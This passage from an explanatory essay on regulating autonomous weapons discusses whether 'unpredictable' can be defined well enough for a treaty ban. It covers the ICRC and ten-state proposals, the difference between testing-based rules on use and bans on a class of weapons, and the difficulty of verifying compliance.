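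Under the consensus rule, Russia or the United States could still block a binding protocol when the two years are over. Treaty supporters could move to the General Assembly, which decides by vote, but Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive. A treaty would bind only the states that join it, though it might still influence others by making certain uses harder to justify.

### Whether "unpredictable" can be defined well enough to ban

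The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people and those that are unpredictable. The ban on targeting people is fairly easy to define, because an engineer can read a weapon's target list and see whether it includes people. "Unpredictable" could mean several things, and under some of those meanings the treaty would ban far too many weapons.

The broadest meaning is that the user does not know exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes this as a feature of autonomous weapons in general, so a ban on this basis would cover nearly all of them, including missile defences that have protected ships for decades. Another meaning is that nobody can explain the model's individual outputs. That would cover almost every neural network, including one that only keeps a camera pointed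 at a truck.

Ten states, including Argentina and the Philippines, proposed in 2021 to ban autonomous weapons "lacking sufficient predictability, foreseeability, reliability, oversight, or explainability", according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Under this wording, a weapon that fell short on any one of the five would be banned, but the proposal does not define how much of each is sufficient. Two governments could therefore get the same test results for a drone and disagree in good faith about whether it is banned.

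A more precise definition would count a weapon as unpredictable in given conditions if its deployer had no test results showing an upper limit on its error rate there. The drone tested on summer roads would then become unpredictable in January, although nothing inside it had changed since July. A ban would therefore have to apply to particular uses of a weapon rather than to owning it. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers is easier to apply because it covers lasers designed to blind people, and experts can judge that from the laser itself.

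Error rates from tests do not cover an adversary who seeks out the worst case. The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can "anticipate and limit" is better suited to this problem, because the deployer can work out the limit by assuming that every output of the model is wrong. On the road in the example, ten drones with one bomb each could harm at most 30 civilians, and in a truly empty area they could harm none. Even a weapon with an opaque model could therefore pass this test if it is used where the possible harm is limited.

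Limits on use should depend on how likely errors are as well as on the worst case. An artillery battery that fires 100 shells at the wrong map reference could also kill a great many people, but armies accept this risk because they have good evidence that such errors are rare. A sensible rule would set a lower limit on the harm a deployer's weapons could do when the deployer has less evidence about errors. If a weapon could change its own weights after approval, the old test results would no longer count as evidence, and only the tightest limits would be acceptable.

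IHL does not require a state to calculate a worst case before launch or to write down the conditions in which it tested a weapon. A treaty that required both would therefore add to existing law, and it would give commanders something definite to check and investigators something to ask for. Critics can reply that such rules just apply existing law. A post at the Lieber Institute makes a similar complaint about the expert group's report, which it says does little more than restate IHL.

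"Unpredictable" can therefore be defined well enough for a rule on use, but not for a ban on a class of weapons. Other states would find it hard to check compliance. They could count the bombs on a captured drone and read its target list if it was unencrypted, but they could not tell by examining the drone whether anyone had tested it in snow.
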